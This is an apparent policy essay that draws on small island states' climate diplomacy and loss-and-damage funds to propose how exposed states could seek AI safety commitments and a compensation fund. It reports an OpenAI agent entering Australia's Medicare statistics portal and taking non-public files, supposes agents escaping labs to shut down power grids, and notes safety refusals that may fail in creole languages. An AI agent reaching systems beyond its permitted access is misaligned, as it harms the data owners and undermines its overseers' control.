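The islands also got the conference to invite an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees, which came out in October 2018. The IPCC found that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5 degrees and more than 99% at 2 degrees. It also found that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments and companies later adopted that date as a target. Two months after the report, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused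 to let the climate conference "welcome" it, although governments had approved its summary by consensus.

### The Paris bargain on liability

Loss and damage took much longer. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of AOSIS, proposed an insurance scheme for sea level rise, but the negotiators left it out of the convention. In 2013 governments created a body to share expertise on the subject but gave it hardly any money. In Paris the islands wanted a separate article on loss and damage, so that nobody could treat it as a branch of adaptation. The United States wanted a guarantee that the article would not lead to lawsuits.

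Each side got what it wanted most. Article 8 of the agreement is devoted to loss and damage, and governments adopted a decision alongside the agreement stating that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. *Evading Climate Liability*, Dhingra's essay for Germany's Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, places this exclusion in Article 8 itself and argues that it frees colonial powers from ever having to answer for their emissions.

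The exclusion is narrower than that. Because it is in the decision and refers only to Article 8, it does not affect claims under other law. When several Pacific states, including Tuvalu and Nauru, joined the convention and later the Paris Agreement, they protected such claims by declaring each time that they were not giving up any rights under the general law of state responsibility. Ten years after Paris, the ICJ agreed that those general rules still apply. A state that accepts an AI agreement without liability should make a similar declaration, since it would lose nothing by doing so.

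Dhingra's argument about money is stronger. She writes that without liability, rich countries' contributions depend on their willingness, regardless of the damage. That was still true in 2022, when governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD). Pakistan chaired the Group of 77 that year, and floods had just displaced nearly 8 million of its people. The European Union dropped its opposition in the final days of the conference, and the United States followed. The disaster in Pakistan, a much larger country than the island states, probably did as much to secure the fund as their thirty years of diplomacy.

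### From a classroom to the Court

Palau and the Marshall Islands announced in 2011 that they would seek an ICJ opinion on climate change, but the proposal never reached a vote. In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu took up the idea after discussing it in class. They founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to Pacific governments, and Vanuatu agreed to lead the effort.

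Vanuatu hired a law firm from Guam, and the students recruited youth groups in other regions to lobby their own governments. Vanuatu then formed a drafting group of 18 countries, which included other island states as well as Germany, New Zealand, Bangladesh and Sierra Leone. Germany's membership made it harder to dismiss the request as an attack by poor countries on rich ones. By the vote in March 2023, more than 130 states were co-sponsors.

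To win broad support from other states, Vanuatu accepted a question that covered the duties of all states and named no emitter. The International Court of Justice answered it in July 2025, more than six years after Pacific Island law students began their campaign.

Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu reached a different court more quickly, without needing a vote in the General Assembly. In 2021 they signed an agreement creating a commission of small island states with the power to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion. The commission requested one in December 2022 and received it 17 months later. The tribunal deals only with the sea, so this route would be of little use for AI, but two small states can set up a similar body while they wait for a majority.

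### Did moral authority work?

| Gain | Main allies | Price | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees in the Paris Agreement, 2015 | Least developed countries, the European Union, finally the United States | A promise of effort, with self-set targets | 7 years from the first demand |
| A separate article on loss and damage, 2015 | Other developing countries | No liability or compensation under the article | 24 years from the insurance proposal |
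| Agreement to create the FRLD, 2022 | The Group of 77 and China, led by Pakistan | Voluntary contributions | 31 years from the insurance proposal |
| The ICJ's opinion, 2025 | Students, lawyers and a drafting group of 18 countries | No named emitter and no binding force | 6 years from the students' campaign |

The AOSIS countries could not threaten anyone, but the 1.5-degree goal would almost certainly not be in the treaty if they hadn't asked for it. Their admirers say they moved large states by moral authority. The United States and the European Union also had their own reasons to side with them in Paris. The islands' support put pressure on China and India to accept regular reviews of every country's targets, which rich countries had wanted for years.

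The opposite view is that AOSIS won wording in climate agreements, but no money or emission cuts. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Dhingra notes that the sea has risen by 3.4 millimetres a year since AOSIS began to campaign for a fund, or about 10 centimetres by 2022. At the time of the Paris Agreement, the UN projected 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century. By 2025, its projection under current policies had fallen to about 2.8 degrees. The Paris goal and cheap solar panels both deserve some credit for that drop, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

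The critics have the stronger case about the results so far. Large states accepted wording that required little of them at the time and refused anything that could have required them to pay. But a text can become more useful later. Before the climate conference in November 2026, Ilana Seid of Palau, who chairs AOSIS, defended the 1.5-degree goal by noting that the ICJ had affirmed it and the General Assembly had backed it. The Jamaica Gleaner's *A reckoning with climate injustice* (2026) also reports that she warned the world may overshoot 1.5 degrees and called for urgent new money for the FRLD.

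This gradual approach is poorly suited to AI. AOSIS needed seven years to get one number into a treaty. At the pace the UN's AI panel reports, the complexity of the tasks AI systems can do would double 12 to 21 times over the same period. Exposed states would have to use the islands' methods but get results much faster.

### What exposed states ask for on AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion of AI.

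The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding months. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This evidence is rough because the submissions came from whoever chose to write, and the government group includes rich countries.

However, the statements made in Geneva support the same conclusion. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The three lawyers who reviewed the meeting for EJIL: Talk! found that delegations were divided over human rights and said very little about where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They thought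 universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

At the end of the General Assembly's annual debate in September, Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired it, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. (A UN official later gave the figure as 135.) Rahman said that many had asked who bears the risks and who is accountable when harm occurs. Countries making climate claims ask the same questions. But the speeches reported in The Straits Times were mostly about the distribution of power and benefits. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, hoped that well-governed AI would widen access to knowledge and feared that badly governed AI would expose critical systems, displace workers and leave poorer countries dependent on technology and rules from elsewhere. Saint Kitts and Nevis, another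 AOSIS member, also asked for a voice in the rules, and its acting prime minister, Geoffrey Hanley, said that his country "intends to participate" in AI, according to SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026).

On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. But Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spoke there mainly about unequal influence, saying that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to such demands by warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global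 governance". On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, which gave a country without a leading AI company a grievance of its own.

### Barbados takes the lead

AOSIS does not appear to have made any statement on catastrophic AI risk. Its recent statements concern warming, the sea and development finance. But one member, Barbados, has acted without the group, holding the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. Guterres co-hosted the summit with the prime minister, Mia Mottley, who was already known for her campaign to reform climate finance.

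Mottley's demands may be the clearest so far from the leader of an exposed state. Asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also said yes to a safeguard set up in advance, an off switch with which her government could cut access to a model in an emergency, and she wanted to make it a condition of purchase. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports both answers. The off switch would stop a system that Barbados had bought, but not an agent that broke in from abroad.

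The summit closed with a more modest call from Guterres for states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply them. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and regional pools of computer chips that several countries could share.

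None of this is binding. The call came with no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to it. The organisers had not tried to negotiate rules. According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, they aimed to make national approaches stronger and more compatible (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). Barbados is at roughly the stage the climate campaign had reached in 1990, but it already has the secretary-general's support, which AOSIS did not have at the start.

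### More access and less danger

A government trying to recruit AOSIS's members for an AI campaign would soon find that their interests differ. Every island benefits when other countries emit less carbon dioxide. Some members export oil or gas, notably Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago, but the group could still agree that the world as a whole should emit less. Exposed states have no similar agreement that the world should have less AI. Most want more of it, sooner and at a lower price, and one AOSIS member, Singapore, is a rich technology centre.

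Demands for access to AI and for safety often don't conflict. A clinic can use a proven model to read scans without any company racing to build a more powerful one, so a government can ask for such tools while opposing the race. The demands conflict when safety requires withholding something. For example, a health ministry might want a capable model that it can run on its own computers without paying a foreign company. It would need a model with published weights, but a safety agreement might forbid companies to publish the weights of their strongest models. The ministry would then lose the cheapest way to get what it asked for.

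Another problem with the Group of 77 as an ally is that it speaks jointly with China, as it did at the Geneva dialogue in July, and China builds frontier AI. Together they can easily agree to demand access to AI, but they will find it much harder to demand inspections in Chinese laboratories.

Many developing countries put growth first in the climate talks too, and in Copenhagen the islands clashed with China and India. AOSIS succeeded because it was a smaller group with one overriding concern, and because it worked with the Group of 77 when it could and sought other allies when it couldn't. An AI coalition would probably also have to start small. Its most likely partners are rich states that build no frontier AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under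 human control. That group and the governments that Barbados brought together could help each other as Europe and the islands did in Paris.

Capacity-building could hold such a coalition together if its members define the term carefully. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, write from Southeast Asia and treat capacity as the foundation of safety. They argue that if a regulator there cannot evaluate a frontier model, the problems it misses affect everyone. They want trained auditors, incident responders and testing tools, as well as a permanent UN workstream on catastrophic risk with members from every region. They concede that their own region has barely begun to discuss such risks. The definition matters because handing out only chips and subscriptions does nothing for safety, while training people to test models gives poorer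 countries skills they want and gives everyone more inspectors.

Caribbean governments could begin with the bloc they already have, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM). Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's technology minister, told a regional conference that one CARICOM position would carry far more weight than 15 separate ones, according to Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). He was thinking more about data protection and Creole speech recognition than about catastrophe. At the same meeting, Alicia Todd, who heads ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments, said everyone is getting access to AI and the real divide is over influence on how companies develop it. If she is right, exposed states should use less of their bargaining power to seek access.

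### A climate panel for AI?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could serve these states as an outside authority, as the IPCC did for the islands. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. They published their preliminary report a week before the Geneva dialogue and met for the second time alongside the summit in Barbados, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) notes.

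The panel works faster than the IPCC. It issued a brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event, while the IPCC took almost three years to deliver the report that the Paris conference had invited. The panel is faster partly because governments do not approve its text line by line, but this also means that no government has agreed to its findings in advance. That loss may be small, given how four governments treated the 1.5-degree report after approving its summary.

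The AI panel's more serious weakness is its limited access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the air and the oceans without help from oil companies, but the AI panel needs to know what happened inside private laboratories. It can learn much of that only from the AI companies or from governments with the power to inspect them. Exposed states could demand early on that developer states give the panel access to incident reports and test results.

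Exposed states could also ask the panel to study their exposure. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said in Barbados that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If developers run most of their safety tests in English, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might well comply in Haitian Creole, and testers could find out within weeks. The islands got their 1.5-degree report because they persuaded a conference to ask for it. Exposed states could make a similar request when the Global Dialogue meets again, in New York in May 2027.

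## Designing a fund to pay for damage

A coalition that asks for compensation has to say who would pay into a fund and what would trigger a payout. AOSIS answered both questions in December 1991, in a draft annex to the climate convention. Governments rejected the draft. When they agreed to create the FRLD 31 years later, they set no rule about who has to pay into it.

### The insurance pool of 1991

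Under the proposal, industrialised countries would finance an International Insurance Pool, and the small islands and low-lying developing countries at greatest risk could claim on it for what they lost to the rising sea. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, reconstructs the proposal from archives and interviews with six people who attended the talks. Most of the credit for the draft goes to Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer who worked for the London foundation that advised the islands.

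Half of each country's contribution would depend on its gross national product and half on its carbon dioxide emissions in the previous year. A country with 20% of the group's gross national product and 30% of its emissions would therefore pay 25% of the bill. The islands adapted this formula from the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, under which mostly European states add public money to the compensation for a nuclear accident. That treaty used the thermal power of each state's reactors where the islands used emissions.

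The formula combines ability to pay with contribution to emissions, but it leaves out all earlier emissions. The drafters may have done this to avoid a fight over historical responsibility, but Toussaint thinks they more likely followed the international fund for oil spills, which bases contributions on the oil each state received the year before. A formula based on the previous year would suit AI, because developers' current activity matters more than their past activity.

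The pool would have paid only under strict conditions:

- Nobody could receive money until ten years after governments adopted the convention. Later commentators explain the wait as time for scientists to get better at tracing damage to its causes.
- Both the speed of sea level rise and its total height had to reach agreed figures.
- Experts would value a country's land and buildings in advance, before any claim arose.
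- The cost of abandoning land or raising buildings could count as a loss. Sea walls could not, because a separate climate fund was supposed to pay for protection.
- The pool would not pay for property that a commercial insurer already covered.

Governments would later agree on formulas for valuing things that nobody buys or sells, and a country that lost its homeland would have to negotiate with the pool's managers. The drafters thought several decades might pass before any claim arose, even if emissions kept growing. Rich countries still refused the scheme, so they were probably more worried about the principle than the immediate cost.

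The proposal did not even require them to accept liability. The nuclear treaties make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault, and add pooled money on top of what the operator pays. AOSIS copied only the pooled part. Wilford thought ordinary liability would not work for climate change because it was too hard to trace a loss to its cause, and the United States opposed any mention of liability. Toussaint objects that pooling spreads responsibility so widely that no country has to acknowledge its own. That drawback was acceptable when nobody could identify a particular emitter's share of the damage. It would be harder to justify for AI, where investigators may know exactly which company's system caused the harm.

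### A fund without a formula

In 2022, the president of the climate conference opened the discussion of funding by reading out an assurance that it would "not involve liability or compensation". This was similar to the exclusion that the United States had obtained in Paris in 2015. The resulting fund differs from the 1991 proposal mainly in who has to pay.

| | Insurance pool proposed in 1991 | FRLD |
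|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, as a treaty duty | Governments and other donors that choose to |
| How much | Half by national product, half by the previous year's carbon dioxide | Whatever each donor offers |
| Which losses | Sea level rise | Sudden disasters and slow changes, including sea level rise |
| What leads to payment | The sea reaches an agreed height and rate of rise | The board approves a country's request |
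| Admission of liability | None | None |

Neither the 1991 scheme nor the 2022 one asks anyone to admit liability. Developing countries agreed again in 2022 to leave out liability, but they did not get the 1991 scheme's binding contribution formula in return. If developer states offer an AI fund on the condition that nobody mentions liability, exposed states should ask for a contribution formula in exchange.

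Avinash Persaud, who advised the prime minister of Barbados on climate finance, argued that "reparations imply payment for past deeds", whereas the fund pays for a resilient recovery. This is a case for keeping contributions voluntary, because governments that would never admit guilt can still support a recovery. Toussaint fears that a fund without any acknowledgement of wrongdoing becomes a form of charity, to which donors give what they feel like giving, and the sums raised so far support this view.

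### What the FRLD has raised and paid

Wealthy nations have pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund since it began, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). They have transferred only part of that, and by mid-November 2026 the fund had paid out nothing.

Countries have requested far more than the fund has available for its start-up phase. When it invited its first applications, 119 countries sent 176 requests totaling about $2.8 billion. Each request can be for $5 million to $20 million. In July 2026 the board raised the money available for this phase from $250 million to $342 million (FRLD, 2026), and it has promised at least half to small island states and the least developed countries. The average request is about $16 million, so $342 million would pay for roughly 21 requests, or one in eight.

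At the July meeting, the board judged projects in only four countries ready for approval: Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti. It then postponed its first awards to a December meeting in Manila to allow more time to assess all the requests. AFP reported that the planned awards totaled $92 million, but it may have confused them with the board's increase to the allocation, which was the same amount. As of 4 December 2026, the fund did not appear to have approved or paid any grant.

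Nepal put the fund under pressure to move faster. In August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock set off floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Nepal wrote to the board, which held an extraordinary meeting on 22 October and set aside $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. The government estimates that reconstruction will cost $4.78 billion. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* notes that the $20 million is less than 0.5% of this cost. Even the whole $822 million would pay for only about a sixth of the rebuilding. Nepal still has to submit a proposal and wait for the board to approve it, and there is no firm timetable.

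The board's members disagreed about what the decision meant. Jan Dusik of the European Union said that it was not a precedent, although the fund could learn from it. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan replied that developed countries should not "define the boundaries for learning". Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, one of the board's two chairs, later told AFP that the fund does not provide emergency or humanitarian aid and is still working out where it fits between the first response and long-term recovery. Designers of a new fund should settle its role before the first disaster, because a government that urgently needs money for hospitals cannot wait for a debate about the fund's purpose.

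The fund's prospects did not improve at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, which ended on 22 November. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that governments could not agree on an overall political text, mainly because they disagreed over whether to mention the move away from fossil fuels. They did agree on 36 separate agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. A separate decision gave the FRLD guidance on its work. But Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, found that developed and developing countries remained far apart on how large and how predictable support should be.

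The United States is not taking part. It pledged $17.5 million to the fund in 2023 but gave up its seat on the board in March 2025. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that it also stayed away from the annual climate conference for the second year running. Yet in September 2026 it announced $31 million in flood recovery support for Nepal, more than the fund set aside. A large donor may prefer to give directly because it can choose the recipient and the timing, and because nobody can then treat the gift as a share of a common debt. The United States could likewise give directly instead of joining an AI fund, which would then lack the country where most of the leading developers are based.

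### Insurance that the victims pay for

Some rich countries would rather support insurance. The Global Shield, which the G7 and a group of vulnerable countries launched in 2022, helps countries buy disaster insurance. It operates outside the climate convention, so it does not have to follow principles such as common but differentiated responsibilities. Toussaint reports that it attracted 65% of the first roughly $300 million in voluntary pledges for loss and damage.

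Insurance pays quickly but usually covers very little of the loss. After Hurricane Irma, a Caribbean insurance scheme paid Antigua and Barbuda $6.79 million, about 3% of the cost of recovery in Barbuda. An African scheme paid Malawi $8.1 million, or 2.2% of its estimated losses. Both governments had joined as premium-paying customers, which is why Persaud called insurance "victim pays, just in instalments". Donors can pay the premiums instead, but the sums stay small. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh secured only $62.9m in climate grants at COP31* reports that Bangladesh will receive €30 million from the Global Shield and loses an estimated $15.2 billion a year to climate impacts.

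Countries could be offered similar insurance against AI damage, since insurers have begun to sell policies against losses from faulty chatbots. A subsidised policy for a central bank or a power company would be worth accepting. But if it replaced a fund, it would have the same defect as climate insurance, because the country at risk would have to keep paying premiums, or depend on donors to pay them, while the company that created the danger paid nothing.

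### Vaccine injuries and private profits

For harm that crosses borders, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several ways of paying victims, including vaccine injury schemes, financial rescues by the International Monetary Fund and nuclear liability treaties.

The vaccine scheme comes closest to what an exposed state might want. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, an international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, had to distribute new vaccines before anyone could rule out rare side effects. Anyone seriously injured would have had to sue a foreign manufacturer and prove fault, possibly in a country with barely functioning courts. Manufacturers feared lawsuits all over the world. Covax therefore offered compensation without proof of fault, financed by a small levy that donors paid on each dose. People who accepted a payment gave up further claims for that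 injury.

Tran finds wide support among scholars for paying AI victims without proof of fault, because outsiders can rarely see why a system failed. The dispute is over who should pay. Governments have a reason to help pay for vaccine injuries, because vaccines protect people other than the patient and governments wanted manufacturers to move fast. But private companies build most AI for profit, and much of what they sell has no comparable public benefit. Tran warns that if governments pay for AI accidents, they risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". Companies would then have less reason to be careful, and governments might compete to offer the weakest rules.

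This is a strong objection to a fund on the FRLD's model, in which taxpayers would provide nearly all the money, but it does not rule out public money altogether. Tran accepts public cover where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, for example when it runs the system itself or develops it with a company. If a state cyber command's AI agent escapes and damages foreign hospitals, that state should clearly pay.

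Tran suggests, less convincingly, that public money is harder to justify for AI because slow government action may do less harm after an AI incident than in a pandemic or a banking crisis. That may hold for a chatbot that defames a mayor, but not for an attack that stops a country's electronic payments. Tran's own list of risks that need an immediate response includes attacks on critical infrastructure. In such a case, a government could reasonably lend money to the fund on the day of the attack and recover it from the developer later.

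### From the disaster to the payment

Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long they take to unfold, and finds that AI poses risks in every category. No single fund could handle all of them. A power cut has a date, a place and a cost, which biased software and the slow decline of a language lack. An AI fund should therefore start with sudden, serious damage to people, property and essential services, and leave gradual harms and lost jobs to other policies.

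The fund would still need a trigger for payment. The 1991 pool had an unusually good one, since anyone can measure sea level. Nothing similar exists for AI, and Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Governments could define an incident by its cause, so that the fund pays once investigators show that an AI system did the damage, but that could take years. Or they could define it by its effect, such as an outage that leaves a million people without power for a day. That is quick to check, but a storm can cause the same outage, so the fund would soon be paying for storm damage too.

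The best answer is probably to use both definitions, one after the other. Take the earlier example in which agents escape from a private laboratory in State A and shut down part of State B's power grid for three days, at a cost of $300 million. With invented numbers for the deadlines and shares, the process could run as follows:

1. Before any incident, State B files an estimate of what a day without power would cost, say $100 million, and outside experts check it. The 1991 proposal also called for valuations in advance. In an AI fund, they would leave a country less chance to inflate its figures once it has a claim.
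2. Within a week of the outage, a technical panel decides whether there is credible evidence that an AI system was involved. If so, the fund pays 10% of the estimated loss, or $30 million.
3. Over the next six months, investigators examine State B's networks and the laboratory's records. If they confirm the cause, the fund pays the rest, adjusted to the real damage.
4. The fund then tries to recover the money from the laboratory.

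The first payment would be more than the FRLD set aside for Nepal, and it would arrive in a week instead of two months or more. The panel will sometimes be wrong. If AI turns out not to have caused the damage, State B could return the $30 million in instalments, or the fund could write off a certain number of mistaken payments so that it can pay quickly.

The third step depends on evidence that the developer holds. The fund's rules should therefore require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to hand over those records after an incident. If a company refuses, or has deleted the records, the investigators should be able to presume that its system caused the damage. Otherwise, the company could defeat a claim by withholding or destroying the evidence. In climate policy, some researchers similarly fear that donors will demand scientific attribution before they help anyone,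 and that poor countries will be unable to supply it.

State B would not have to prove fault to be paid, but fault should matter in the last step, when the fund decides how much to recover. Germany and Austria raised the issue of fault when governments drafted the first nuclear liability treaty, because making the operator pay for everything could let other careless people escape responsibility. In an AI fund, a laboratory that took every reasonable precaution might owe a fixed share of the loss, while one that skipped its tests would owe all of it.

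The company closest to the victims may not be the right one to charge. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's published model. If the chatbot harms patients, the local firm is the easiest to find, but it may be a start-up with little money and no way to inspect the model's training. The fund should charge the American company if the fault lies in the underlying model, and the local firm if that firm removed the safeguards. In many cases both will be partly at fault, which is another reason to pay the victims first and argue about each company's share later.

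The fund also needs a deadline for claims. The nuclear treaty that covers much of Western Europe generally allows ten years for property damage and, since an amendment, thirty for injuries, because radiation can cause illness long after an accident. An AI fund should also allow more time for injuries, since ten years is more than enough for claims from a power cut but might be too short for an engineered virus with lasting effects on health.

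### What a 1% levy would raise

The obvious way to make developers pay is a levy on their revenue. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and in August Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and both are run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year. Neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months.

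On those figures, a 1% levy would raise:

- OpenAI: 1% of $70 billion = $0.70 billion a year
- Anthropic: 1% of $65 billion = $0.65 billion a year
- Together: $1.35 billion a year

In one year, two companies would contribute more than one and a half times what governments have pledged to the FRLD since it began. That would cover four incidents a year like the one on State B's grid. A levy works well for harm of this size and hardly burdens the companies.

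The 1% levy does not work for a catastrophe. If an AI failure caused $100 billion of damage, the levy would take about 74 years to cover it at $1.35 billion a year. Raising that amount in ten years would require a rate of about 7.4%. If the companies' revenue grew by 30% every year, a 1% levy would reach $100 billion in about 12 years, but the systems would probably become more dangerous over the same period, and the disaster might happen before the fund was full, even as early as the second year.

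A fund can also borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from future levies. At 5% interest, $1.35 billion a year would repay a loan of about $21 billion over 30 years. Interest on $100 billion would be $5 billion a year, far more than the levy brings in. Lenders would also hesitate, because a company that caused a $100 billion disaster may not have much revenue afterwards.

Somebody else would therefore have to cover the largest losses, and the nuclear treaties do this with several tiers of private and public money. If states provide the last tier, the formula from 1991 offers a way to divide it. Computing power can replace carbon dioxide, just as carbon dioxide replaced reactors. With the partly invented shares used earlier to divide a $100 billion bill, the result would be:

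| | Share of GDP | Share of computing power | Payment towards $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 75% | $50.5 billion |
| China | 17% | 15% | $16 billion |
| Rest of the world | 57% | 10% | $33.5 billion |

An exposed state with 0.1% of the world's output and no AI industry would owe $50 million, half of what it would owe if contributions were based on GDP alone. The 1991 AOSIS proposal would have charged it nothing, because only industrialised countries would have paid into the pool. Exposed states should insist on a similar exemption, but it should not cover any state that hosts frontier AI development.

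A levy on revenue also has weaknesses. One that covered only OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer. A company that publishes its model's weights for free may earn very little from a system that does a lot of damage, so a levy based partly on computing power would be harder to avoid. Companies would also try to pass the levy on to customers. A hospital in Ghana that pays $10,000 a year for an AI service might then pay $10,100, in effect contributing to its own compensation. This is tolerable at 1%, but at 7.4% exposed states would have good reason to ask for an exemption for their public services.

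### Keeping the fund from becoming a licence

Once a company has paid its 1% into the fund, it may believe that it owes nothing more to the people it endangers, and its lawyers will certainly argue this. A flat levy makes the problem worse, because a careful laboratory and a reckless one with the same revenue pay the same amount.

The rate should therefore depend on conduct. Suppose developers pay 0.5% of revenue if independent inspectors approve their safety measures and 2% if they do not. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue would owe either $350 million or $1.4 billion. The difference, more than $1 billion a year, would pay for a lot of testing. This works only if the inspectors can tell safe practices from unsafe ones. If they can't, companies will learn to pass the inspection without changing their practices.

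The fund also should not take away the right to claim damages. Without that right, the fund's maximum payment would become the most a company could ever owe, however badly it behaved. Covax asked people to give up further claims because it needed manufacturers to deliver quickly, but an exposed state has no such reason to hurry a frontier model to market. A court can subtract whatever the fund has already paid, so that nobody is compensated twice for the same loss. This would meet the objection developers will raise, that they cannot be expected to pay both a levy and damages.

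Victims can become careless too. A government that expects compensation may put off replacing old hospital software. The fund could reduce payments to states that ignored basic precautions, but many exposed states cannot afford those precautions, and penalising them for being poor would be unfair. AOSIS addressed this in 1991 by pairing its pool with a second fund for sea walls and other protection. An AI fund could likewise spend part of its income each year on backup systems and trained staff in the countries most at risk. Exposed states would then also benefit from the fund even if no disaster happened.

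Tran's objection also applies to public guarantees for the largest losses, since taxpayers would be protecting private companies. But the guarantees would give the developer state's finance ministry a direct interest in the safety of the country's AI laboratories. If a failure at one company could cost the United States $50 billion, the Treasury would have a reason to ask for inspections that no foreign government has been able to obtain. The Treasury would have an equally strong reason to deny that an American system was involved, so neither the developer state nor the company should appoint the investigators.

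## When a handful of companies is the source

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so investigators of a serious AI accident would have few suspects. Climate change, by contrast, has many scattered sources. This difference affects every step of an exposed state's claim, and it makes some older rules on reactors, satellites and refrigerants a closer match for AI than the climate treaties are.

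### Combined effort and the weakest link

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by how many countries have to take part in providing them. These goods, such as a stable climate, benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. Cutting emissions depends on the combined effort of all countries, so a few can stay out without doing much damage. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro could ignore climate change without noticeably affecting it.

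Other goods, which economists call weakest-link goods, depend on whichever country contributes the least. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the example of smallpox, whose last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If Somalia had failed to isolate that patient, the disease could have spread again, whatever other countries had done.

Preventing an AI catastrophe is more like eradicating smallpox than cutting emissions, because one participant's failure can undo everyone else's work. Suppose ten companies build frontier AI, and each careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, while a careless one has a 5% chance. Nobody knows the real figures, but with these, and assuming the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1% if all ten companies are careful and about 6% if one is careless.

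| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten are careful | 1.0% |
| One is careless and nine are careful | 5.9% |
| One is careless and the other nine halve their own risk | 5.4% |

If nine companies do extra work to reduce the risk and a tenth is careless, the extra work barely helps, but persuading the careless company to match the others would bring the risk back to 1%. With emissions, if nine of ten equal emitters halved theirs and the tenth doubled its own, the total would still fall by 35%.

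AI only partly fits the weakest-link argument. A careful company can limit the damage a careless one does, for example by finding and helping fix a weakness in hospital software before the careless company's agent exploits it. Some AI harms also build up gradually from many sources. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put mass unemployment and the erosion of shared facts in this category, and note that responsibility for them is spread across many actors. The weakest-link argument applies to misuse, accidents and loss of control.

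When a single company could cause a disaster, a developer state cannot use the small emitter's excuse that its share is too small to matter. A company with only 2% of the world's AI computing power could still cause it. Rich states also have a selfish reason to pay for safety tests in poorer ones, just as they gained from eradicating smallpox because they could stop vaccinating. But a reckless state also gains bargaining power, because the others need its cooperation most.

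### The Medicare breach

Australia had a small but real test of these ideas in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government released in November:

- 19 June, Australian time: an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public files.
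- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing past test and training runs.
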